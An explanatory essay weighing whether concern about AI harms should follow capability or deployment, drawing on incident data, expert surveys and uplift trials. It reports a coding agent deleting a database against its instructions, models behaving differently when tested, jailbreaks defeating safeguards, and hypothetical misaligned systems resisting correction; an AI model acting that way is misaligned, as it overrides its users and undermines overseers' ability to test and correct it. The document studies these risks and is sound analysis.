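# Should concern about AI harms follow how capable a system is or how far it has been deployed?

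## What capability, deployment and harm mean

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems can cause harms ranging from a wrongly refused benefit to help with building a weapon, and researchers, companies and legislators disagree about which systems deserve the most concern. Some focus mainly on capability, arguing that today's systems do limited harm and that later, stronger ones could do far more. Others focus mainly on deployment because they think harm depends on where and how widely people use a system. On this view, a simple program with authority over people can do more damage than a strong model that stays in a laboratory.

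This disagreement is partly about facts and partly about vocabulary. "Deployment" has two common meanings that can easily diverge, and people who say they are "concerned" about AI may mean any of three things.

### What a system can do and what it tends to do

A coding assistant, such as Claude Code from the AI company Anthropic, is a program that writes, changes and runs software for a user who describes the task in ordinary words. Its capability is what it can do when testers get the best out of it. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), of the research organisation Apollo Research, define capabilities as the behaviours a system can perform under ideal conditions, and add that these may differ greatly from what it does in realistic ones. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) takes up a philosophical definition, on which a system has a capability if and only if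 it would reliably succeed if it "tried", and separates having the capability (competence) from showing it (performance). When an assistant fails to find a security hole, it may be unable to find it, or the testers may have given it too little time or the wrong tools. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, also report that models now distinguish tests from real use more often, so dangerous capabilities could go unnoticed before deployment.

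Propensity is what a system tends to do in ordinary use. Two assistants may be equally able to delete a customer database, but one may do it on a vague hint while the other stops to ask. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) tested four propensities, including risk aversion and ultracrepidarianism (the habit of giving opinions on matters one knows nothing about), and found that they made systems with similar capabilities perform differently in predictable ways. In *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (2026), researchers use instructions to push a system along a scale from −3 to +3, then score its answers against an interval on that scale. The interval has an upper bound as well as a lower one because a system can have too much of a propensity. Capability tests don't penalize a coding assistant for programming too well, but it can be too cautious if it asks permission before every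 line.

Harmful acts may need very little capability. Stix and colleagues describe how a Replit coding agent deleted an entire database although its instructions forbade it to modify the code. Deleting a database takes one command. The damage occurred because the agent acted against its instructions and had access to an important database. Researchers call a system misaligned when it pursues aims, or uses means, that its developers and users did not intend. Stix and colleagues distinguish misalignment from malfunction, though either can lead to the same loss.

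Access covers the tools, permissions, data and authority that people give a system. Stix and colleagues divide it into affordances (the routes by which a system can affect the world) and permissions (what it may do along those routes). In their example, a system can post on a social media site only if it can reach the site and has permission to publish there. Similarly, an assistant that works on a copy of the code cannot destroy the live customer records. Such restrictions work only as long as the system cannot break through them or persuade a user to lift them, and Stix and colleagues think it plausible that much stronger systems will be able to do both.

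A safeguard is any measure that makes harm less likely or less severe. Safeguards include limits on access, a model's refusals, monitoring of what it does, and security against theft. For the coding assistant, requiring a person to approve every deletion lowers the chance of losing the database. A good backup doesn't change that chance, but it makes the loss much less severe.

### Two meanings of deployment

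Deployment can mean a stage in the life of one model. The developer trains and tests the model, often uses it internally, may then offer it to a few customers, and may eventually release it to everyone. For a general release, the developer can keep the model on its own servers and sell access, or it can publish the model's parameters so that anyone can download, run and change them. As Bengio and colleagues point out, such an open-weight model cannot be recalled, and its safeguards are easier to remove.

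Internal deployment is a developer's use of its own model before or without public release. The users are few and all employees, but Kwon and Casper (2026) note in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* that developers often run "helpful-only" versions inside the company, which comply with any request. Developers may also give these versions access that no customer gets, such as permission to change experimental code or start training new models. A year earlier, *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) called the idea of looser safeguards inside companies speculative, because outsiders could see so little.

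Researchers disagree about what counts as internal deployment. Most of the definitions in *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025), including one from Meta, cover only models restricted to the developer's own people and perhaps a few outside experts. Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, reject this restriction because a model on public sale may also generate training data or maintain the company's infrastructure. They count any model that does such privileged work inside the developer. Their objection has force, since one model can be at two stages at once, sold to the public and used to develop its successor.

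The boundaries between the stages are also unclear. Kwon and Casper observe that a company may move from experimenting with a model internally to relying on it daily without any moment that clearly counts as deployment. Slattery, Saeri and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Risk Repository*, likewise warn that developers release, monitor, retrain and update models in continuing cycles. They gathered risks from 74 published frameworks and found that 62 percent were described as arising after deployment and 13 percent before it, while the rest span both or have no stated timing. These percentages are shares of the risks described in the frameworks, and the repository does not cover how often each harm occurs or how severe it is.

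Deployment can also mean adoption, or how widely society uses AI and in which roles. This shifts the focus from a model to a hospital, an army or a country. Bengio and colleagues report that at least 700 million people used leading AI systems each week in early 2026, with usage at over half the population in some countries and probably under 10 percent across much of Africa, Asia and Latin America. Stix and colleagues compare two systems with different roles in the same army, one that scans and transliterates archived documents and one in active use for targeting. A malfunction would be far worse in the targeting system, even if it were no more likely there.

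Deployment can mean the stage a system has reached, such as general release, or its adoption, meaning how widely it is used. A model can reach general release and have hardly any users, while an old scoring program that nobody would call advanced decides cases in every welfare office of a country. Laws use the word in both senses. Kwon and Casper explain that in the state laws of California and New York, to "deploy" a model is to make it available to a third party, which is a stage (both laws have separate rules on internal use). The European Union's AI Act, which Digital Policy Alert reproduces, uses the word for adoption and defines a "deployer" as a person or organisation that uses an AI system under its own authority, except for private use. So a bank that runs a chatbot is a deployer in Europe, whereas in California the company that released the underlying model is the one that deployed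 it.

### Expected harm

To set a rare disaster beside a common nuisance, one needs a single measure. In the European Commission's *Article 3*, the definitions article of the AI Act, risk combines the probability that harm occurs with its severity, and Bengio and colleagues define it the same way. With the number of uses added, this becomes a sum anyone can do:

expected harm = number of uses × chance of harm per use × severity

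Severity is how much damage a harm does, measured here in dollars. Suppose people use a chatbot a billion times, and one use in a million leads to a loss of 100 dollars. That makes 1,000 losses, totaling 100,000 dollars. Now suppose a company uses a strong model a hundred times on critical work, and each use has a one-in-a-thousand chance of causing a loss of 10 million dollars. On average, that makes 0.1 losses, totaling 1 million dollars.

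The company's hundred uses carry ten times the expected harm of the chatbot's billion sessions. An observer would probably conclude the opposite, because the chatbot produces about a thousand complaints, while there is about a nine in ten chance that the company's hundred uses will produce no loss at all. But ten times as many chatbot sessions would make the expected harms equal, and popular products do grow that fast.

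Capability directly affects both the likelihood and the severity of harm. A better AI assistant makes fewer mistakes when coding, which can make harm less likely, but it is also more useful to criminals, which can make harm more likely. This added usefulness is called uplift, which is how much better people do at a task with an AI system than with the tools they already had. A more capable system can also cause more severe harm if it is misused or has the wrong aims.

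Moving a model to a later stage mostly changes how often it is used and what kind of people use it, but access and safeguards often change at the same time, which changes the likelihood and severity of harm. Adoption raises the number of uses, and the role that people give a system largely determines how bad a failure can be. The factors also affect one another. Stix and colleagues expect that as systems improve, economic and strategic pressure will lead people to give them broader access and more critical work, so capability indirectly affects the number of uses too.

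The expected-harm formula gives an average, which doesn't show whether losses come one at a time or all together. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, point out that when many institutions depend on the same model, their failures may coincide. A thousand 100-dollar losses spread over a year are an annoyance, but if a thousand failures happen in one hour, in systems that depend on each other, they may cost much more than 100 dollars each. Sienicki and Sienicki also reject the view that more capable AI simply means greater danger. They are equally wary of multiplying capability, autonomy and access into a universal score, because these matter to different degrees on different paths to harm. That objection doesn't apply to the expected-harm formula, which multiplies frequencies and losses without specifying their causes. For the same reason, the formula alone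 can't settle whether capability or deployment matters more.

### How harm can change as capability grows

Harm is monotonic in capability if more capability never means less harm. On a graph with capability along the bottom and expected harm up the side, the line would never fall from left to right.

Harm can rise steadily with capability. Theft by hacking might follow this pattern, if every improvement in coding assistants helps thieves find more security holes. Harm can also fall and then rise. A weak assistant breaks the software it should repair, a better one breaks less, and a very strong one makes possible some kinds of damage that were out of reach before. Slattery and colleagues' catalogue has separate headings for the two ends of this range, "lack of capability or robustness" and "dangerous capabilities". Harm can also peak at middling capability, because people don't trust a poor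 assistant with a live database, but they may give access to a middling one that still makes mistakes serious enough to wreck the data. An excellent assistant seldom makes such mistakes.

Which curve fits depends on the harm in question and on what else changes along the way. Sienicki and Sienicki express one such dependence as a gap:

G(t) = C_AI(t) − C_control(t)

C_AI(t) stands for what AI systems can do at time t that has serious consequences, and C_control(t) for the combined ability of developers, governments and institutions to understand, limit and interrupt it. The gap widens when capability grows faster than control, but it can narrow while capability is still rising if control grows faster. The equation is shorthand, because nobody has a common scale for the two quantities. Sienicki and Sienicki note that a widening gap does not prove danger, because the safeguards may have been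 stronger than necessary to begin with.

How harm changes with capability matters for anyone who writes rules. A capability threshold (a level of capability at which a policy or law requires stronger safeguards) will cover the most harmful systems if harm rises steadily with capability, but a high threshold will miss them if harm peaks at intermediate levels.

### Three kinds of concern

Someone who says AI deserves concern may mean that it is doing harm now. This is a claim about the total harm AI currently causes, and incident records and surveys provide imperfect evidence about it.

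They may instead mean the worst harm that AI could do, whatever its probability. Stix and colleagues rank such cases by severity and by persistence, which is how hard the harm is to interrupt once it has begun. They reviewed published scenarios of loss of control, in which people can no longer effectively direct or stop an AI system, and found 12 concrete enough to plot. Eight involved great damage that people could still contain, and four were at the level of human extinction. The deleted database ranked below all 12, none of which matched anything that had happened yet.

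Or they may mean that precautions must start soon. How soon depends on how long a safeguard takes to build and whether anyone can undo a mistake. A developer that wants to keep an open-weight model from criminals has to decide before release, because it cannot do so afterwards. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" in which governments that act too early may entrench measures that do not work, and those that wait for conclusive evidence may leave people exposed.

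People's views on present harm, future harm and when to act can vary independently. A welfare lawyer may believe that crude scoring programs do most of the harm today, that future systems could do the worst of it, and that rules for those systems can wait until the evidence is better. An engineer may agree about both present and future harm but want to start work on safeguards now, because a reliable one takes years to develop. A hospital manager may doubt that AI will ever cause a catastrophe and still want early rules, having seen that institutions rarely give up a system once their staff depend on it.

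## The argument that later systems deserve more concern than present ones

The usual argument for worrying more about later AI systems than about present ones has five premises:

1. AI has done only limited harm so far.
2. The harm has stayed limited mainly because AI systems cannot yet do very much.
3. Their abilities will keep growing.
4. Some harms that stronger systems could cause would be irreversible.
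5. Precautions against an irreversible harm are useless unless they are in place before it happens.

The conclusion is that concern should grow with capability, and that work on safeguards should begin before the harm appears.

Concern about later systems is urgent because the harm they cause could be irreversible. If a chatbot gives bad tax advice, its developer can correct the fault and compensate the customers, so it is reasonable to wait for complaints and learn from them. That method fails for a mistake that kills everyone. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, describe two ways AI might lead to human extinction. People might misuse AI or have an accident with it, for example in making a biological weapon, or a misaligned system might resist when people try to correct it. The second route usually presupposes a system at least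 as capable as people across a wide range of tasks. A less capable system could help make a weapon, so the argument can apply well before anyone builds a system that matches people so broadly.

The most doubtful premise is probably the explanation of why harm has stayed limited. At least four things can limit a given kind of harm: what systems can do, the safeguards on them, the access that people give them, and the number of people who want to misuse them. In a simple model, the harm cannot exceed the lowest of the four limits:

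harm ≤ min(capability limit, safeguard limit, access limit, attacker limit)

Suppose that capability limits yearly losses from one kind of fraud to $1 million, access limits them to $20 million, safeguards to $50 million, and the number of interested criminals to $80 million. The lowest limit applies, so losses can't exceed $1 million. If systems become ten times better at the fraud, the ceiling rises to $10 million. If they become a hundred times better, it rises only to $20 million, because access is then the lowest limit. If safeguards had limited losses to $1 million from the start, better systems would not have raised the ceiling.

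Real limits are not independent in this way, because a stronger system may also overcome the safeguards and restrictions on it. Still, the model shows that the argument holds only if capability is the lowest limit today or if growth in capability also raises the other limits.

### OpenAI's statement of May 2023

OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (May 2023), by Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, argues that later AI systems deserve more concern than present ones. By superintelligence they meant future systems far more capable than even artificial general intelligence, which is AI that can do most intellectual work about as well as people. They thought it conceivable that within ten years AI would exceed expert skill in most domains and do as much productive work as one of the largest corporations.

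OpenAI's 2023 post "Governance of superintelligence" said that the risks of then-current AI systems felt "commensurate with other Internet technologies" and that society's likely ways of handling them seemed appropriate. It said superintelligence would need special treatment because it might threaten humanity's existence, and so "we can't just be reactive". It named nuclear energy and synthetic biology as earlier technologies of this type.

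OpenAI proposed basing oversight on capability. It wanted the leading developers to coordinate, perhaps by agreeing on a maximum yearly growth in capability. It expected the world to eventually need an authority like the International Atomic Energy Agency to inspect and restrict any project above a threshold of capability or computing power. It thought companies and open-source projects should be free to develop models below the threshold without licenses or audits. It also warned that applying similar standards to much weaker technology would draw attention away from the systems that mattered most.

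The comparison with internet technologies is less reassuring than it may sound, since email and social media have enabled fraud and harassment on an enormous scale. OpenAI was also selling the systems it thought needed no license. This commercial interest doesn't make the claim false, but it is a good reason to look for evidence from other sources.

### GPT-2

The argument already had a test case in GPT-2, a language model (a program that produces text by predicting what comes next) that OpenAI announced in February 2019. OpenAI feared that people would use it to write misleading news, spam and abuse in bulk, so it released the model in stages, with a small version in February, larger ones in May and August, and the full model in November.

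In *Machines of Ruthless Efficiency*, the security researcher Nicholas Carlini (2025) describes a dinner that OpenAI held in San Francisco in 2019 to discuss the implications of GPT-2. Carlini went as Google's representative, intending to argue that OpenAI's caution was unreasonable. Six years later, Carlini thinks this view was correct about GPT-2, which did "exactly zero damage to anyone", but correct for the wrong reasons. In Carlini's account, GPT-2 was too incompetent to do harm, and the people who had warned about what future tools like it might do were right.

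The staged release of GPT-2 probably doesn't explain the lack of damage, because anyone could download the full model from November 2019, and no wave of harm followed. The model's weakness is a better explanation. Still, no one could verify "zero damage", since a spammer who used GPT-2 would hardly have reported it.

GPT-2's harmlessness was therefore no evidence about stronger models, just as a toddler's failure to open a lock doesn't show whether the lock is good. But GPT-2 is also an argument against raising alarms too early. OpenAI delayed a useful research tool by nine months to prevent a harm the tool could not have done, and people who hear several false warnings may ignore a later one that is correct. Which lesson to draw depends on whether models keep becoming more capable, and Carlini makes that the first step of the case. Carlini says readers who don't expect models to improve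 much will take the rest for science fiction.

Developments since 2019 have supported those who expected growth. Carlini also reports that models became about 100 times cheaper over three years, and a fall in price can matter as much as a gain in skill. Growth has been uneven, however. The *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), a yearly survey of the field from Stanford University's institute for human-centered AI, describes a test of whether models can tell what someone believes from what is true. When a third person held the false belief, newer models were 95 percent accurate, against 79 percent for older ones. When the user held it, the figures were 62.6 and 52.5 percent. A system can thus become much more useful to a criminal or a company while remaining poor at noticing that the person it is advising is mistaken.

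Carlini's essay arranges harms by how much better models would have to become to cause them, rather than simply dividing systems into harmless present ones and dangerous later ones. Automated phishing (tricking people by email into giving up money or passwords) needed models hardly better than those of March 2025, and mass surveillance needed slightly better ones. Mass unemployment would take considerably better models. Systems that could help one person build a biological weapon, or that might take control themselves, would require the most improvement. Concern starts early and rises gradually in this version of the argument, whereas OpenAI's proposals had a single threshold.

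### How limited the harm has been

The claim that AI has done only limited harm can refer to the worst single event or to the total harm. It is fairly well supported for single events. Stix and colleagues found that no event had yet matched any of the 12 loss-of-control scenarios they plotted.

The total harm from present systems can still be large. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) planned to count financial losses above 10 billion dollars as catastrophic. In pilot tests they had to raise the threshold to 100 billion, because published estimates already put the yearly damage from some AI risks above 10 billion. Such harm need not involve any event that makes the news. Carlini thinks it entirely plausible that errors by AI systems could do a billion dollars of harm spread over a few hundred million people. With 300 million victims,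 that is a little over three dollars each, a loss few people would notice or report.

The main public records of AI harm are incident databases. The AI Incident Database, launched in 2020, collects documented cases in which AI caused harm or nearly did, and human editors review each submission. According to Stanford HAI, it recorded 233 incidents in 2024 and 362 in 2025, a 55 percent increase. Until 2022, the yearly total had stayed under 100. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly wealthy countries, runs a monitor that gathers incidents automatically from news in many languages. Its monthly count peaked at 435 in January 2026, with a six-month average of 326.

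The OECD monitor records almost as many incidents in a month as the AI Incident Database does in a year. This difference comes from how the two collect incidents, and it is much larger than the growth in recorded incidents from one year to the next. Both methods also depend heavily on what journalists choose to cover. Stanford HAI warns that the AI Incident Database leans toward English-language media and conspicuous cases, and that its editors keep adding incidents to past years, so older totals change.

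A rising count of incidents doesn't show that AI has become more dangerous to use, because nobody counts the uses. Stanford HAI reports that generative AI (systems that produce text, images and the like) reached nearly 53 percent of the population within three years, and that 88 percent of organizations now use AI. If uses doubled between 2024 and 2025, a 55 percent rise in incidents would mean about 22 percent fewer incidents per use. If uses grew by a quarter, it would mean about 24 percent more. Total harm could grow in either case, which is what matters to the people harmed. But only more incidents per use, or more severe ones, would suggest that the systems themselves had become more harmful.

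A survey of business leaders by the AI Index and the consultancy McKinsey does not depend on journalists. In both 2024 and 2025, 8 percent of organizations reported at least one AI incident. Among those, the share with three to five incidents rose from 30 to 50 percent, while the share with one or two fell from 42 to 29 percent. A minority of companies may have been using AI more heavily, or they may have become better at noticing failures. The survey left out China and relied on what managers knew and were willing to admit.

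Yearly counts also don't measure severity. The 2025 cases that Stanford HAI describes include a series of scams in which fraudsters used AI-generated videos of the Chinese actor Jin Dong to persuade fans, mostly older women, that they were in a private relationship with him. Some sent money, and one nearly divorced her husband. A database may count a campaign with many victims and a single offensive chatbot reply as one incident each. Severity ratings only partly solve this problem. The AI Incident Tracker at MIT rates the harm in cases from the AI Incident Database, so it depends on the same selection of reported events.

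These records are consistent with the claim that AI has caused no catastrophe, but they cannot show that the total harm is small. The estimates of more than 10 billion dollars a year suggest it isn't.

### What has kept the harm down

Proponents of this argument attribute the lack of a catastrophe to the weakness of AI systems. That explanation works for GPT-2, but later models had safeguards, and some of these evidently mattered. In July 2025, shortly after xAI relaxed the safety filters of its chatbot Grok, users got it to produce antisemitic language and praise for Adolf Hitler. Screenshots spread within hours across X, the social network Grok is built into. xAI removed the posts and temporarily suspended Grok's text replies. Grok did not have to become more capable for this to happen, because the filters had been blocking output that the model could already produce.

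Safeguards also look weaker against people trying to defeat them. On AILuminate, a safety test, several leading models earned ratings of "Good" or "Very Good" in ordinary use. Stanford HAI reports that every model did worse when testers used jailbreaks, prompts written to get around a model's refusals. If safeguards are the lowest limit on harm and determined attackers can break them, harm could rise sharply without any improvement in the models. That possibility is a reason for early concern, but it has little to do with growing capability.

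Limited access is another explanation. Researchers have known for decades how to fool machine-learning models with specially made inputs, and Carlini, who specializes in these attacks, thinks defenses improved far too little in the past decade. The weakness does little damage while models only produce text for a person to read. Carlini imagines a bank that lets a model approve business loans. Criminals discover a string of characters that makes the model approve their applications, and then collect thousands of loans worth a few million dollars each. The model could be one that already exists, with nothing changed except its new authority over the bank's money.

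Perhaps few people have wanted to use AI for serious harm, or found it worth their while. Until recently, a criminal had to spend hours or days on research to write a victim a convincing personal message, so the effort paid off only for rich targets. Carlini adds that most people aren't ruthless enough to cheat the elderly out of their savings. A model does the research in minutes at a small fraction of the cost, and it can be trained to persuade better. The shortage of attackers therefore depends partly on capability and price, which supports the argument for more concern about later systems. This fits what happened after the American fabric retailer Joann filed for bankruptcy in January 2025, when scammers quickly put up many fake Joann shops. Stanford HAI notes that AI tools now let criminals copy a real site in minutes and translate it into several languages without writing any code.

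Finally, harm may appear limited partly because data is missing. Carlini points out that people rejected by tenant-screening or hiring programs usually cannot learn why. Someone who doesn't know that an AI system made a mistake cannot report it to a database. Developers also disclose less about their models than they did. Their average score on a transparency index fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, and information about the effects of models after release was among the largest gaps. Under-reporting weakens the premise that harm has been limited, though it seems unlikely to conceal a disaster with thousands of deaths.

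No single explanation covers all of these cases. Filters limited Grok's hate speech, cost limited personalized fraud, and restricted access limits the damage that an easily manipulated model can do in a bank. Weakness best explains the absence of harms that no system has yet been able to cause, which include most of the irreversible ones. The argument is therefore strongest for the worst harms, while fraud, discrimination and bad advice already deserve concern.

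### What 272 experts expected

Saeri and colleagues tried to compare such risks directly through a Delphi study, in which experts give anonymous ratings with reasons, read each other's ratings and reasons, and may then revise their own. The study ran in three rounds from September to November 2025. Of the 272 experts, who came from 37 countries, 214 completed every round. According to MIT's summary, *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, the experts included risk managers at banks, staff of the British and Korean AI safety institutes, professors, and policymakers from national governments.

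The experts considered 24 risks, but rated the severity only of those they knew about. For each of these, they divided 100 points among five levels of harm, according to how likely they thought each level was over the next five years. Level 3, "substantial", meant for example 1 to 99 deaths, and level 4, "severe", meant up to a million. Level 5, "catastrophic", meant more than a million deaths, more than 100 billion dollars in losses, or something comparable, such as the worldwide collapse of democracy. They did this once assuming that governments and organizations would add no further measures against AI risks, and once assuming that they would take practical, cost-effective ones.

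Dangerous capabilities, such as skill at deception, cyberattacks or weapons design, ranked at the top. The experts gave them an average severity of 3.49 out of 5 and a 21.5 percent chance of catastrophe with no further measures. The opposite problem, lack of capability or robustness, covers systems that fail to perform reliably when conditions vary. It was not among the five most severe risks, the fifth of which averaged 3.44, so its own average was no higher than that. The experts still put its chance of catastrophe above 5 percent, as they did for every risk on the list. Similar numbers of panel members claimed expertise in each subject, 120 in dangerous capabilities and 127 in lack of capability or robustness.

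The ranking supports the view that concern should follow capability, but less strongly than it may seem. Saeri and colleagues defined dangerous capabilities as those that increase a system's potential to cause mass harm, so the definition itself favored a high rating. AI-enabled weapons and cyberattacks, which tied with dangerous capabilities at 3.49, overlap with them. Competition among developers and states, which leads them to release unsafe and error-prone systems too quickly, also scored 3.49. False information that systems produce inadvertently ranked fifth, with a 12.8 percent chance of catastrophe, and it is a reliability failure already present in today's systems.

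The experts also estimated that practical safeguards would lower the chance of dangerous capabilities causing a catastrophe from 21.5 to 12 percent. If they are right, harm will depend heavily on what governments and companies do while capability grows. But 12 percent is still very high by the standards of other industries.

The least expensive financial catastrophe on the scale costs 100 billion dollars, so a 21.5 percent chance of it over five years is an expected loss of 21.5 billion. An AI risk that already does 10 billion dollars of damage a year will do 50 billion over the same period if nothing changes, which on this rough calculation is more than twice as much. The two become equal if a catastrophe costs about 233 billion dollars, and at 1 trillion the expected loss is 215 billion. The scale had no upper end, and the experts may have been thinking of deaths or lost freedoms instead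 of money. The 21.5 percent estimate therefore doesn't settle the question by itself. The case for putting later harms first depends on how bad the worst of them would be and on the fact that nobody could repair them.

The probabilities may be too high. Saeri and colleagues point out that their experts had no track record as forecasters, and that specialists tend to give higher probabilities to extreme outcomes than good forecasters do. The team invited 826 experts, directly or through colleagues, and 163 took part. People worried about AI may have been more likely to accept. Forecasting tournaments have put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2030 at 0.01 to 0.35 percent, but they counted only disasters that kill about 800 million people, so their figures aren't directly comparable with the panel's. The panel disagreed most about the probability of catastrophe, particularly for risks with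 no historical precedent, such as dangerous capabilities.

The risks ranked differently on a separate question, which asked all the experts to choose the three that worried them most. Dangerous capabilities, which 21.6 percent included, ranked behind weapons and cyberattacks, concentration of power, and deliberate disinformation. Overreliance on AI came eighth, although it was twentieth for severity. So even specialists do not decide what to worry about by severity alone.

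### The objection that this view neglects people harmed now

Critics reply that focusing on hypothetical disasters draws attention away from people AI is already harming, such as the families whom the Dutch tax authority wrongly accused of benefits fraud with the help of a simple scoring program. Swoboda and colleagues collected versions of this objection from the press and blogs. The researcher Timnit Gebru calls talk of existential risk a diversion by people who invest heavily in AI companies. Frederike Kaltheuner of Human Rights Watch wants to focus on known problems, including misinformation, biased data and the loss of privacy. The philosopher David Thorstad argues that companies use the subject to look responsible while doing little about the harm their own products cause. Within the industry, Nick Clegg, then head of global affairs at Meta, also said that current problems deserved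 full attention.

Swoboda and colleagues turn the objection into a formal argument. The first premise is that discussion of existential risk increases hype and investment in AI, lets technology executives dominate the policy debate while they call for self-regulation, lets companies frame that debate around future risks, and leads politicians to write laws for future systems. The second premise is that if the discussion has these effects, it distracts from present harm.

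Swoboda and colleagues then ask whether each effect exists, whether talk of existential risk caused it, and whether it would distract anyone. Investment in generative AI did grow almost eightfold in a year, to 25.2 billion dollars, but they find no evidence that warnings about extinction caused this. They think a simpler explanation is that the success of ChatGPT brought in the money and the rapid development that followed brought on the fears. More money could also pay for work on both present and future problems. Many executives did sign a well-known public statement on extinction risk, but so did academics, politicians and members of civil society who had no shares to protect.

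*Existential Risk Narratives About AI Do Not Distract from Its Immediate Harms* (2025), by Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, reports three online survey experiments with 10,800 participants. Hoes and Gilardi showed participants news headlines about AI's catastrophic risks, its immediate harms, or its benefits, and then measured what worried them. Headlines about catastrophe made participants more concerned about catastrophe but no less concerned about immediate harms. Participants worried more about immediate harms than about catastrophe whichever headlines they saw.

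This is good evidence against the idea that the public has a fixed amount of worry to divide. It applies less to institutions, which have fixed budgets. A regulator with 20 inspectors cannot send the same people to a welfare office and an AI laboratory at the same time, and a parliament has a limited number of days for hearings. In its 2023 statement, OpenAI asked that weaker systems be exempt from licenses and audits so that the focus would stay on stronger ones. Whether or not anyone followed this advice, it shows that the argument about later systems can be used to justify doing less about present ones.

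The five premises do not require that. Someone can accept all of them and still spend most of this year's enforcement budget on hiring software, because the harm is already happening and the remedies are known. Carlini thinks that the two camps should be allies, and that many of the dangers that sound like science fiction are familiar ones taken a step further with better models. Some measures serve both purposes. A rule that companies must report serious failures would help rejected tenants and give early warning of something worse. Where the measures differ, the objection has force, and how much effort each deserves has to be argued separately.

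### Which systems count as present

Which systems count as "present" and which as "later" depends on when the argument is made. When OpenAI compared the risks of "today's systems" to those of other internet technologies in May 2023, its strongest public model was GPT-4, released two months earlier. Someone who repeats that sentence in December 2026 is talking about systems that counted as later ones in 2023, so the judgment may have been right in 2023 but wrong now.

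A harm expected only from later systems can also quickly become a concern about current ones. In March 2025 Carlini said models could obviously cause havoc if they became able to find unknown flaws in the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, but treated this as a matter for better models. By 2026, well under two years later, AI systems were finding serious flaws in widely used software.

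The argument is also very hard to refute if it gives no date. If ten years go by without a disaster, its defenders can say each year that the dangerous system is the next one. They may be right, since a system could behave well until it was strong enough to do otherwise, as the philosopher Nick Bostrom has argued. A useful version of the argument therefore names the ability in question and gives a period. Saeri's team gave a period. According to MIT FutureTech, the research group behind the Delphi study, the team asked experts how likely each level of harm was "over the next 5 years (2025-2030)". In late 2030 anyone will be able to check which catastrophes occurred, although a single period can't show whether 21.5 percent was a good estimate.

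Dates also help determine when precautions must begin. If systems acquire a dangerous ability at time T, and the safeguard against it takes L years to build, work has to start by T − L. Suppose someone in March 2025 expected the ability in two to six years, and the safeguard took three years to build. If the ability arrived in March 2031, work could wait until March 2028, but if it arrived in March 2027, work should have started in March 2024, a year before the estimate was made.

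## How capability raises the worst possible harm

Evaluators cannot observe a catastrophe before it happens, so they infer how dangerous a model is from a chain of evidence. They start by comparing its score on a benchmark, a fixed set of test questions or tasks, with the scores of human experts. They may then run an uplift trial, in which some people attempt a task with the model and others attempt it without. A threat model, which describes who might do harm, by what steps, and what stops them now, relates the trial's results to real-world harm. Evaluators use it to estimate how much more likely or severe that harm has become.

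### From a test score to an estimate of harm

A benchmark exaggerates a model's ability if the answers were in the model's training data. OpenAI worried about this when GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, scored 100 percent on ExploitBench, a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) explains that the company built a second version of the test from 20 serious flaws disclosed more recently, and that Astra still did much better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Benchmarks can also be too tidy. Tests built around images from scientific papers may miss the ambiguity of ordinary work, so OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* introduces 100 routine tasks in reading raw laboratory data.

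In early 2025, OpenAI's model o3 outperformed 94 percent of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, according to METR (2026), an organization that tests AI models. A beginner might get less help from o3 than this result suggests, because specialists wrote the questions in technical language, and a beginner may not know what to ask or notice when an answer is wrong.

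An uplift trial compares how well people perform a task with and without AI. Researchers have to assign people to the two groups at random, since those who choose to use AI may already be more skilled. Even a good trial shows only whether AI made a difference for the people, tools and tasks it included.

The threat model can be wrong about what stops attackers. If a lack of materials stops most would-be attackers, better advice changes little. It can also be wrong about who the attackers are, for example if it is built around a beginner when someone with a degree is more likely.

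The step from uplift to actual harm has the least evidence behind it. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* asked forecasters what it would mean if a future laboratory trial found that AI made novices five times as successful. They associated that result with a doubling of the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak, presumably because they thought other obstacles would remain. Such outbreaks are too rare to check this judgment against, and a ratio also means little without a starting point. Doubling a one percent chance of an outbreak adds one percentage point, while doubling a one in a million chance adds almost nothing. Turner's (2026) review, *AI Biosecurity Benchmarks and Real-World Risk*, is mainly about the gap between such measurements and an estimate of real-world risk.

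### The Active Site trial

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest randomized trial of AI help for beginners in a physical biology laboratory. The trial ran for eight weeks in the summer of 2025. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues recruited 153 people with minimal laboratory experience for the research organization Active Site. They randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and 76 to use the internet alone. Everyone worked without human guidance on five tasks that together modeled a virology workflow. The developers had switched off the models' safety classifiers, programs that detect and block dangerous requests.

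The main outcome was completing the three core tasks, which four of the 77 people with AI did (5.2 percent), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6 percent). The ratio of the success rates was 0.79, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The data are therefore compatible with anything from AI cutting the success rate by three quarters to AI more than doubling it, up to about 2.6 times.

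The interval is so wide because hardly anyone finished. The team had planned for success rates of 18.8 percent without AI and 40.4 percent with it, and experts and experienced forecasters had predicted 12 and 27 percent in a survey. Because the actual rates were so low, the trial had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting a true doubling of the odds of success, and a 73 percent chance of detecting a tripling. The lack of a significant difference is therefore weak evidence that AI made no difference.

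The other results suggest a small benefit. The AI group had higher success rates on four of the five tasks and was ahead at 21 of the 22 tracked steps. In an analysis added afterwards, Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical one 1.42 times as likely, with a 95 percent credible interval (the Bayesian counterpart of a confidence interval) of 0.74 to 2.62. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. Between the second week and the eighth, the AI users' belief that the models were helping them fell, while the people without AI became surer that it would have helped.

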